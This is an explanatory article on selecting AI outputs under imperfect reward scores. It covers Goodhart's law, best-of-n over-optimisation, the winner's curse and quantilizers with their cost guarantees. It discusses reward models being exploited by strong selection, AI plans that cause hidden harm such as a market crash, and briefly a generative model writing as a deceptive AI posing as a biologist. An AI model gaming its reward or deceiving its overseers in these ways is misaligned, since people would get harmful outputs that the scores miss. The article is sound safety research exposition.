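# Choosing outputs under an imperfect score: one optimum or several candidates

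## Why the highest-scoring output is often not the best

Many computer systems produce an answer, a plan or a design by generating several possible outputs and using a score to choose among them. The score usually measures something that tends to go along with what the designers want, such as a helpful reply, because the goal itself is slow or expensive to measure. An output can therefore rank first because it is good or because the score overestimates its quality. A system that searches harder for high scores finds more of these errors.

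This is a case of Goodhart's law, named for a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. The usual wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Selecting on an imperfect score often works well, so that wording is too strong if taken literally. The practical questions are how far such selection works and what to do once it stops working. The options include choosing at random among the good outputs, selecting less strongly on the score, and passing several candidates to a later judge.

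### Terms and two cases

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball coach who drafts players on height alone. Height is the *proxy reward*, the computable score that the coach uses to choose and that only approximates what the coach wants. The *true reward* is how well a choice serves the aim behind the proxy, which here means how well the person plays. The people who turn up for the trial are a sample from the *base distribution*, the distribution of outputs before any selection. Someone's *proxy percentile* is the share of the base distribution that scores lower on the proxy, so a person taller than 90% of those who might turn up has a proxy percentile of 0.9.

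*Best-of-n* draws *n* outputs from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, like a coach who takes the tallest of *n* people. The winner's proxy percentile averages *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 0.99 when *n* is 100. Raising *n* only moves the choice further up the proxy's ranking.

For a language model, the base distribution is the model's own spread of answers to a prompt. The proxy reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and the reward model learned to predict the log odds of their choice. Best-of-n on such a score can work well. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, best-of-64 beat a version trained by reinforcement learning, and even best-of-4 significantly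 raised human preference.

Choosing the highest-scoring output can also go wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) lists the answers that best-of-n picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?". A small reward model provided the proxy score, and a much larger "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward.

| *n* | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
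|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole that lets water through | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between *n* = 10 and *n* = 100, the proxy score nearly quadruples while the answer goes from right to absurd. This is *over-optimisation*: selecting so hard on the proxy that the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. The last row is a reason not to rely on a single prompt. Its answer, a pothole, has the highest gold score, although most people would say "a sponge", so the gold model evidently makes errors too. Gao and colleagues also caution that single questions do not follow the clean trend of the averages.

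### The winner's curse

The simplest error to reason about is independent noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus noise, where the two are independent and standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of √2. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 2.5 as the expected largest of 100 standard normal draws. The highest proxy reward among 100 outputs therefore has an expected value of √2 times that, or about 3.55.

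Its expected true reward is only half of that, about 1.77. The half follows from symmetry: true reward and noise have the same distribution, and the selection depends only on their sum, so on average each supplies half of it. Gao and colleagues prove the general version for normal variables, in which the true reward's share of any excess over the average is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

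Anyone who took the winner's score at face value would expect a reward of 3.55 and get 1.77. Most of that gap is reward that was never available. Choosing by true reward from the same 100 draws would have yielded about 2.5, so the noise lowered the reward by roughly 0.7.

In auctions this is called the winner's curse. The highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same effect for decisions in general, using an example with three options. When all three are truly worth the same, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. When the true values are one unit apart, the average overestimate is 0.54. At three units apart it is 0.07, and the chooser picks the right option 98% of the time. (These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007); the original paper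 gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.) The overestimate is therefore largest when the options are nearly equal, which is also when a wrong choice loses the least value.

*Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form of the problem to beat, with the remedy "just use Bayes!" In the example with 100 draws, that means halving every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same output wins. The correction fixes the forecast, but it can change the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, because shrinking the noisier scores more can change the order.

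With normal noise, selecting from more candidates also keeps raising the expected true reward, however large *n* becomes. The best of 10,000 has an expected proxy reward of about 5.45 and an expected true reward of about 2.72. The gap between the two is wider than for the best of 100, but its expected true reward is higher.

### When more selection does harm

The true reward can fall only if the errors have a different shape, such as heavier tails than the true reward, which make extreme errors much more common than extreme merit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work through several distributions of independent error. When the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, the true reward climbs and then levels off. With power-law errors, it climbs, drops sharply, and ends at the average of the base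 distribution, the same as with no selection.

The true reward can add at most 1 to the score, so an output that scores 50 has an error of at least 49. Because the errors are independent of the true reward, one that large is as likely to fall on a bad output as on a good one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, then keeping only outputs above an ever higher proxy threshold brings the expected true reward back to the base average. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without bound as the threshold rises.

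Selecting only the highest-scoring outputs can be a mistake even when the proxy correlates strongly with the true reward. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no more narrowly than the top 49% when the correlation is 0.9, and the top 14% when it is 0.99. When errors are normally distributed, that advice would be far too cautious, because the true reward never falls as selection narrows.

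If a score's errors are independent of the true reward, the selected outputs cannot be worse on average than the base distribution, because a better output is always at least as likely to clear a given threshold as a worse one. Selection can do worse than no selection only if the errors depend on the true reward and bad outputs are concentrated among the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang build an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward, but has a thicker tail where the true reward is lower. Pushing the proxy up then drives the expected true reward down without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that in one such dependent case, the true reward falls faster when the errors have a lighter power-law tail. Knowing how heavy the tail is therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of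 selection without also knowing which outputs have the large errors.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) provides the usual names for the ways selecting on a proxy can fail. *Regressional* Goodhart is the winner's curse, in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. One of the paper's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its range, so the relation between readings and damage learned in ordinary weather no longer applies. A coach who picks the tallest of thirty people at a trial faces mostly the regressional kind, but one who searched the whole world for the tallest person might well find someone with a growth disorder who has trouble running.

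Their taxonomy has two more categories. In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skills and the scores become a worse measure of everything else. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the metric. Selecting from a fixed base distribution involves neither, unless something in that distribution is already trying to game the score.

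Heavy-tailed independent noise does not fit this scheme well, because it is noise but can still produce a fall. How much this matters for language models is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two openly available reward models were mostly close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous case on random strings of tokens. They also think the noise is probably not independent in practice. Two models are a small sample, but the evidence suggests that errors that depend on the output are the more likely cause of harm.

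### The first systematic measurement

People had often seen over-optimisation in language models before Gao and colleagues measured it carefully in 2022. Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation, and later work has examined the rise and fall under newer selection methods, but their set-up and curves are still the usual reference point.

Tracing a whole curve takes a very large number of human judgements, which had made it too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then selected answers on a proxy's score, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning (which adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring answers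 become more likely), and recorded the gold score. On average, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To put both methods on one axis they used the *KL divergence*. For any output, the probability ratio is how many times likelier the output is after selection than under the base distribution. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the selected outputs. For best-of-n it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which comes to about 5.9 at *n* = 1,000 and 10 at *n* = 60,000. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and a gold score of zero for the unselected model, the fitted curves are

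$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where α and β take different values for the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to zero at *d* = α/β, so at four times the KL divergence of the peak the whole gain has gone. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

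The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at the start, so it cannot be right there. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same rise and the same fall, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

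Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They reach this explanation partly by elimination, because normally distributed noise cannot cause a fall. They acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also cause one.

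The gold model is convenient, but it also limits what the experiment can show. It shares an architecture with the proxies, so its errors may well overlap with theirs in ways that a person's would not. The experiment also cannot measure any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want.

Outside language, the pattern is common but not universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied the true and proxy rewards across small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

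### Three things called "several candidates"

Advice to "consider several candidates" can refer to any of three procedures. Suppose a system has drawn 100 answers, and the one with the highest proxy reward is worthless.

Best-of-n draws many candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Here it returns the worthless answer every time. Drawing more candidates doesn't prevent this, because each extra draw is another chance to find an output that the proxy overrates.

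A system can instead choose at random among the high-scoring answers, which is the idea behind quantilizers. If it chooses evenly among the top ten and one of them is worthless, it returns the worthless answer one time in ten. The drawback is that it would also return a brilliant top-scoring answer only one time in ten.

The system can also return all ten outputs and let someone else choose, much as labellers chose between pairs of summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The list will then always include the worthless answer. Whether that does any harm depends on whether the judge spots the problem or is misled by the same feature that inflated the answer's proxy score.

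## Quantilizers: sampling at random from the top fraction

A *quantilizer* ranks outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, and samples at random from it. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the rule and wrote it up for a workshop at AAAI-16. Her earliest post in GreaterWrong's index of forum posts on quantilization is dated 28 September 2015.

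MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market. If its proxy reward is profit alone, a profitable plan scores well even if it crashes the market. A system that looks for the most profitable plan would choose such a plan if it made the most money.

One older answer is *satisficing*, which means accepting any action that is good enough. This leaves open which of the acceptable actions the system takes. It could even build a second system that maximises profit, since that would easily be good enough. Taylor's rule chooses at random, with probabilities that come from the base distribution. If the base distribution consists of what human traders do, and traders almost never hand their decisions to an unrestrained maximiser, a quantilizer will seldom do so either.

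### The procedure

The rule has four steps:

1. Choose a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take or a language model's own answers to a prompt.
2. Rank the outputs by proxy reward.
3. Keep the highest-ranked outputs that together make up a fraction *q* of the base probability.
4. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The fraction *q* measures probability, not the size of the scores. With *q* = 0.1, the rule keeps the highest-ranked tenth of what the base distribution produces, even if some of those outputs score far below the maximum. At *q* = 1, the rule is the same as sampling from the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes ordinary maximisation over the outputs that the base distribution can produce.

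The table works through the arithmetic for a trading system with five possible actions. It lists them from lowest to highest expected profit, with illustrative probabilities.

| Action | Base probability | Probability at *q* = 0.25 | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold cash | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| buy an index fund | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| buy individual shares | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| trade on short-term price swings | 0.09 | 0.36 | 4 |
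| set off a crash and profit from it | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 |

The three most profitable actions have a total base probability of 0.20, so they all fit within the top quarter. Dividing each probability by 0.25 makes each action four times as likely, for a new total of 0.80. The index fund falls on the boundary of the top quarter and gets the remaining 0.20. The quantilizer sets off the crash 4% of the time, whereas a maximiser would do so every time.

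A quantilizer needs a rule for actions whose scores tie at the cutoff. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, orders tied actions arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits the leftover probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. Under either rule, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

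GreaterWrong describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design, and a commenter at Forethought, a research newsletter, calls training one an open problem. Training is hard to get exactly right because a network that learns to copy the top fraction only approximates it, and the guarantees below hold for the exact distribution. But a system that can sample from its base distribution doesn't need this training. It can generate 100 answers and pick one of the ten highest-scoring uniformly at random, as in the earlier example.

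This shortcut keeps exactly the same limit on the probability ratio. Suppose the base distribution produces an answer with probability *p*. Among 100 draws, it appears 100*p* times on average. Each appearance has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, so the answer's final probability is at most 10*p*, the same limit as for an exact quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. The average proxy percentile is slightly lower, about 0.946 instead of 0.95. A very small *q* also requires many draws, at least a thousand per answer for *q* = 0.001.

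### Why the hidden cost stays limited

Let *D*(*x*) be the base probability of output *x* and *Q*(*x*) its probability under the quantilizer. Outputs inside the top fraction *q* have *Q*(*x*) = *D*(*x*)/*q*, those on the boundary have at most *D*(*x*)/*q*, and the rest have zero. So *Q*(*x*) ≤ *D*(*x*)/*q* for every output.

Now let *c*(*x*) be a hidden cost, meaning some harm that the proxy leaves out. It can be any function at all, as long as it is never negative. Then

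$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;\sum_x \frac{D(x)}{q}\,c(x)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times what it would be under the base distribution. According to MIRI's summary, this limit is 10 times for a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% and 100 times for one that picks from the top 1%.

This limit holds even if nobody knows what the cost is. In the trading example, if a crash does 100 units of damage and nothing else does any, the expected cost is 1 for the base distribution, 4 for the quantilizer and 100 for the maximiser. The quantilizer's cost reaches its limit because all the damage lies in the part of the ranking that it keeps. If the damage were spread evenly over the ranking, the quantilizer's expected cost would equal that of the base distribution.

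The same inequality limits the probability of any particular disaster. Setting *c* to 1 for disastrous outputs and 0 for all others shows that when *q* = 0.1, a disaster with a base probability of one in a million has a probability of at most one in 100,000. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even though nobody has checked the apples.

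The limit applies to averages, so a single draw can still be terrible. It is also relative to the base distribution, so it gives little protection when that distribution is dangerous. The limit applies to good outputs too, so a brilliant plan that the base distribution produces once in a million draws becomes at most ten times more likely.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Many other rules would also limit the hidden cost, but Taylor's second result is that none of them gets more proxy reward than a quantilizer for a given limit on the worst-case hidden cost. The result assumes the designer knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the base distribution has a known limit, *k*. A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this result more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe way of behaving.

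The proof has two steps. The first shows that a selection rule's worst-case expected cost depends only on *t*, the largest factor by which the rule raises any output's probability. Suppose a rule *S* raises one output's probability by this factor, from *p* to *tp*. Since the designer knows only the average cost, the entire hidden cost could sit on that output. A cost of *k*/*p* there and zero everywhere else has exactly the permitted average of *k*, and its expected value under *S* is *tk*. By the same inequality as before, no cost function that meets the premise gives a higher expected cost.

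Limiting the worst-case cost to *k*/*q* then means that no ratio may exceed 1/*q*. The second step is to get as much proxy reward as possible within that limit. The best way is to raise the probability of the highest-scoring output by the full factor of 1/*q*, then do the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This is what a quantilizer does. Any other rule within the limit could get more proxy reward by moving some probability from a lower-scoring output to a higher-scoring one.

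The best rule involves chance because the theorem is for designers who don't know which actions cause hidden damage. In the trading example, always trading on short-term price swings would avoid the crash and earn more than the quantilizer's average profit from the index fund. But it would also raise the probability of short-term trading from 0.09 to 1, a factor of about 11. If the hidden damage lay there instead, the expected cost would be about 11 times the base cost, compared with at most 4 times for the quantilizer. A designer who knows that the crash is the only danger should simply forbid it.

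Carey points out that many methods that combine imitation with maximisation put no limit on worst-case harm when there is a continuum of possible actions. These methods reward an action partly for its proxy score and partly for resembling human demonstrations, then choose the single action with the best total. Each action in a continuum has a base probability of zero, so choosing any one makes the ratio of its new probability to its base probability infinite, however much weight the method gives to resemblance. Worst-case harm is also unlimited if a rule ever takes an action that the base distribution never takes, because that action's harm doesn't affect the average harm under that distribution.

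This proof assumes the worst about where the cost lies, which is a demanding standard. One reply to Alex Altair's question on the forum LessWrong, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023), gives a possible reason for assuming the worst, which is that strong selection on a score behaves like a search for the score's errors. The reply's writer isn't satisfied with that reason and would like versions of the theory that build in different knowledge about how the proxy relates to the true reward. The writer seems right to want this. The optimality theorem is correct under its premise, but a designer who knows more than the theorem assumes can often do better.

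### Setting *q* from a cost budget

When the guarantee is the reason for using a quantilizer, it also supplies the value of *q*. Suppose a designer estimates that the average hidden cost under the base distribution is 0.01 and is willing to accept 0.05. The quantilizer's cost is at most 0.01/*q*, and keeping this within 0.05 requires

$$q \ge \frac{0.01}{0.05}=0.2.$$

A smaller *q* gives more proxy reward, so the designer takes the smallest value allowed, 0.2. If the acceptable cost were below 0.01, no value of *q* would guarantee staying within it, because even *q* = 1 only reproduces the base distribution.

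The weak point is the estimate of 0.01. If the real figure is 0.03, then *q* = 0.2 permits a cost of 0.15, three times the budget. *Embedded Agency* asks how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk, and warns that turning up the risk setting will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The failure won't show up in the average proxy score, which never falls as *q* gets smaller.

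The average cost is much harder to estimate when costs are rare and severe. An average cost of 0.01 could come from a 1% chance of losing 1 unit or a 0.01% chance of losing 100 units, and the guarantee is the same for both. A designer who inspects 100 base outputs has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first case, but only a 1% chance in the second.

According to MIRI, Taylor also considered "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain chosen by the designer, so harm outside it doesn't count towards the budget. This would let a system have large effects where people want them while limiting its effects inside the domain, but someone still has to define that domain.

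### When the proxy also misses benefits

Taylor's guarantee assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out is a cost, but a proxy can also leave out benefits. For example, if customer-service calls are scored on speed, an employee gets no credit for noticing a gas leak and telling the caller to leave the house. Selecting the fastest calls could remove that benefit, and adding up only the hidden costs would leave out that loss.

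Carey writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus an *implicit reward*, which can be positive or negative. He assumes that the implicit reward averages at least −*k* over the base distribution. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave something important out of the score, but must then show it in the demonstrations. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how large the implicit reward could be in either direction.

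Suppose first that the implicit reward never exceeds some ceiling *M*. The gap between the ceiling and the actual implicit reward is then never negative, so Taylor's inequality applies to it. Under the base distribution this gap averages at most *k* + *M*. Under the quantilizer it averages at most (*k* + *M*)/*q*. Subtracting that from *M* and adding the proxy reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{true}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{proxy}]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,M.$$

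With *M* = 0 this is Taylor's case, and for *k* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.2 the possible loss is 0.05. Raising the ceiling *M* to only 0.1 increases the possible loss to 0.45, because unscored benefits can offset severe losses in the base average. Suppose 99% of base outputs carry an unscored benefit of 0.1 and the other 1% carry an unscored loss of 10.9. The implicit reward then averages −0.01. If the harmful outputs all score in the top fifth, the quantilizer returns one of them 5% of the time, and its average implicit reward is −0.45.

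The result changes if the implicit reward has a floor, −*L*, but no ceiling. A quantilizer with *q* below 1 never returns outputs ranked below its cutoff. All the unscored benefits could lie in those outputs, and every output it does return could have the largest possible loss, so it can guarantee only its average proxy reward minus *L*. A maximiser has the same possible loss but a higher proxy reward, so its guarantee is better. Imitating the base distribution guarantees the average base proxy reward minus *k*.

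Some numbers make the comparison easier. Let the proxy reward equal the proxy percentile, with *k* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.2. If the largest loss is 0.3, the maximiser guarantees 0.70, the quantilizer 0.60 and imitation 0.49. If the largest loss is 0.8, imitation still guarantees 0.49, while the maximiser drops to 0.20 and the quantilizer to 0.10. The quantilizer comes second or last, and never first. Carey's proof shows why mixing the two approaches doesn't help: the guarantee of any rule is at most a weighted average of a maximiser's and an imitator's, so it can't exceed the larger of them. (The theorem itself puts the limit at the smaller of the two, which is too strong, since a maximiser can always achieve its own guarantee.)

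If the hidden loss has no lower or upper bound, only imitating the base distribution guarantees a limit on the expected loss. Any other rule makes some outputs more common and others less common. If an output that becomes more common has a huge hidden loss, and one that becomes less common has a matching hidden benefit, the two can cancel out under the base distribution but produce an arbitrarily large expected loss under the new rule.

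| Limit on the implicit reward | What a quantilizer with *q* < 1 guarantees | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| never above *M* | average proxy reward − *k*/*q* − *M*(1 − *q*)/*q* | a quantilizer, with *q* suited to the scores |
| never below −*L* | average proxy reward − *L* | maximisation or imitation, whichever guarantees more |
| none | nothing | imitation |

Open-ended tasks probably belong in the last row, since an action with far-reaching effects can do a lot of unscored good or harm. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper lists a related weakness, which is that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The first row better fits narrower tasks, where the demonstrator does little unscored good and the main concern is unscored harm.

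A missing guarantee doesn't mean the method will fail, though. Independent, normally distributed noise is unbounded, so it falls in the last row, yet stronger selection still always raises the expected true reward. In Carey's own experiments, quantilizers also beat maximisers even on tasks where the theory gave no guarantee.

### The one-per-cent example

*The one-per-cent example* shows how a quantilizer's true reward changes with *q*. An output's true reward equals its proxy percentile for the bottom 99% of the base distribution, as ranked by the proxy, and is −1 for the top 1%. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on best-of-n, also expresses average true reward as a function of the proxy percentile.

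For *q* of at least 0.01, the quantilizer draws evenly from the percentiles between 1 − *q* and 1. Its expected true reward is

$$\frac{1}{q}\left(\int_{1-q}^{0.99}u\,du-0.01\right)=1-\frac{q}{2}-\frac{0.01995}{q}.$$

The part 1 − *q*/2 is the average proxy percentile of the outputs the quantilizer returns, and the last term is the hidden cost. The proxy scores outputs in the top 1% at 0.995 on average, but their true value is −1, so it overrates them by an average of 1.995. These outputs make up 1% of the base distribution, so the average hidden cost before any selection is 0.01995. The quantilizer multiplies that by exactly 1/*q*, so the example is also a worst case for Taylor's guarantee.

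| *q* | Average proxy percentile | Chance of an output worth −1 | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 2.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 5% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 10% | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 20% | 0.58 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 50% | −0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 100% | −1.00 |

In the table, the proxy score keeps improving as *q* shrinks, but the true reward peaks at *q* = √(2 × 0.01995), or about 0.1997, and then falls sharply. Below about *q* = 0.04, the quantilizer does worse than the base distribution with no selection. Random choice alone therefore offers little protection if the top fraction is too narrow.

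Halving or doubling *q* from its best value of 0.2 gives the same reward, 0.75. Larger errors are worse when *q* is too small, because the reward can then fall to −1, while the largest *q* still yields 0.48.

The best *q* also depends on how bad the flawed outputs are. If the top 1% were worth −10 instead of −1, the average hidden cost would be 0.10995 and the best *q* would be about 0.47. The expected true reward would then be 0.53, compared with 0.39 for the base distribution. Even at the best setting, a severe flaw in one output out of a hundred removes most of the benefit of selecting by the proxy.

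### Cutting off the very top

If the damage is all at the very top, the example suggests leaving out the top actions. In 2023, Altair asked why not sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or simply take the action at the 99th percentile without sampling.

In the one-per-cent example, sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles avoids every flawed output and gives an expected true reward of 0.945, compared with 0.80 for the best ordinary quantilizer. Always taking an output just below the 99th percentile gives almost 0.99.

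Both figures depend on knowing where the flaw is. Suppose the outputs worth −1 lie between the 95th and 96th percentiles instead. An ordinary quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 then has an expected true reward of 0.754. The version without the top 1% gets 0.728, because it excludes good outputs and returns flawed ones 11% of the time instead of 10%. A rule that always takes the output at the 95.5th percentile would return a flawed one every time.

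Trimming weakens the general guarantee for the same reason. Sampling from a band that holds 9% of the base distribution multiplies the probability of each output in the band by 1/0.09, or about 11.1, while sampling from the full top 10% multiplies it by 10. The trimmed rule therefore has a higher worst-case cost and a lower average proxy reward. It is strictly worse when we don't know where the cost lies, as the optimality theorem implies.

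But designers often have some reason to suspect the extreme scores. One reply to *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* points out that if the proxy gets worse quickly enough towards the top of the ranking, the best rule can leave out the top. If the designer knows the full distribution of a heavy-tailed error and of the true reward, the designer can calculate the best percentile, and the system should take that output every time instead of drawing at random. The writer adds that the answer is sometimes quite sensitive to small errors in the designer’s beliefs about those distributions. In the one-per-cent example, a small error could matter a great deal, because the output at the 98.9th percentile is worth 0.989 and the output at the 99.1st is worth −1.

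The other reply accepts trimming for single decisions, such as stacking blocks, where a 99th-percentile action is good enough and most of the danger comes from edge cases at around the 99.99th percentile. It is much less optimistic about a task like curing cancer, where people would hardly ever take the useful actions, so a rule that keeps the system close to ordinary human behaviour also makes it unlikely to find a cure. Lowering *q* only partly helps. If the base distribution produces a successful plan once in a billion draws, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 produces one at most once in a million, and its limit on hidden costs is a thousand times the base level.

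## Choosing the distribution to sample from

A quantilizer limits hidden harm only relative to its base distribution, and MIRI cautions that the method "depends strongly" on how designers specify that distribution.

A usable base distribution has to produce harmful outputs very rarely and successful outputs often enough for selection to find them. These requirements often conflict, because people and systems that can solve a hard problem can usually do more damage too.

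### Human demonstrations, pretrained models and further-trained models

Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them, as with the human traders in the stock-market example, but there are rarely enough recorded demonstrations. Carey used 380 recorded games of video pinball as one base distribution, and the top 1% of those leaves only about four games to learn from. In his experiments, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in a simulated hopping task, which had the most demonstrations (3,835). In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. A small *q* needs a lot of data, but we can't conclude from these three tasks that the amount of data made the difference, because they differ in many other ways.

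A pretrained language model, trained only to predict text, removes this shortage because it can produce any number of outputs for any prompt. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests a prompt that describes a good person who wants to accomplish the task and then introduces their plan. However, the prompt also fits someone who only thinks they are good. Adding that the person is extremely capable should produce better plans, but it also makes bad outcomes more likely.

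The 1/*q* limit is relative to whatever distribution the prompt produces, so it doesn't cover that change of prompt. If the new prompt makes a harmful plan 50 times as common, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can make it 500 times as common as it was under the old prompt.

Developers usually train a model further by reinforcement learning before releasing it. This training makes the model succeed more often, which allows a larger *q*, and may reduce the harms that the training penalised. But it has also already selected the model's outputs on a proxy reward. A model that has only been pretrained is therefore easier to reason about, and is the better choice when it succeeds often enough, though on hard tasks it often won't.

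### When success is rare

The main objection to quantilizers, already raised about curing cancer, is that hard tasks need rare outputs. Suppose an output drawn from the base distribution succeeds at a task with probability *s* and causes serious harm with probability *h*. The same output can do both, like a drug that cures a disease and destroys the liver. Even if the proxy ranks every success at the top, a quantilizer succeeds with probability *s*/*q* (for *q* no smaller than *s*). Near-certain success therefore requires *q* to be about *s*, and the upper bound on the probability of harm is then about *h*/*s*.

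The table shows what this means when the base distribution causes harm once in 100 million draws.

| Base success rate | *q* for near-certain success | Minimum draws per output | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00000001 | 100 million | certain |

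Increasing *q* leaves the worst-case ratio of harm to success at *h*/*s*. In the third row, making *q* ten times larger lowers the limit on harm to 1 in 1,000 and the chance of success to 1 in 10. Only a better base distribution, or knowledge of where the harm lies, can improve the ratio.

The last column shows the worst case, in which all the harm lies among the top-ranked outputs. On hard tasks, some of the harm probably does lie there, because plans that achieve something extraordinary tend to have other large effects.

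In the one-per-cent example, a quantilizer failed when *q* was too small and gained little when *q* was too large. Sometimes no small value of *q* works because the proxy is bad and all the high-scoring outputs are harmful.

One alternative is to keep every output whose score is close to the maximum, say within 10% of it. This avoids mediocre outputs but makes it more likely that only harmful ones remain. It also removes the fixed limit on the probability ratio. If only one in a million outputs from the base distribution scores that high, the rule makes such outputs a million times more likely.

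Designers can also change the task so that safe ways to succeed are common. For a robot that makes paperclips, they could cap the reward at one paperclip and leave suitable metal and tools within reach. If one safe way to earn the full reward exists, there are probably many similar ones, so a quantilizer has a good chance of picking one. This approach depends on people correctly predicting that a safe way exists, and it works only for tasks that people already roughly know how to do.

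### Whether quantilizing adds anything to a generative model

Jermyn argues that quantilizing has little advantage over using the generative model that supplies the base distribution. A single sample from a model of good people is about as safe as a good person, but also about as unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Taking the best of many samples produces more powerful plans, but they are less typical of the people the designer trusts. For example, the model might write as a biologist more capable than any alive today, or as a deceptive AI posing as one.

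Jermyn also objects to the amount of computing power required. Selecting the top one in a million takes about a million draws and provides only about 20 bits of selection, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. He thinks the computing power would probably be better used to train a larger model for longer.

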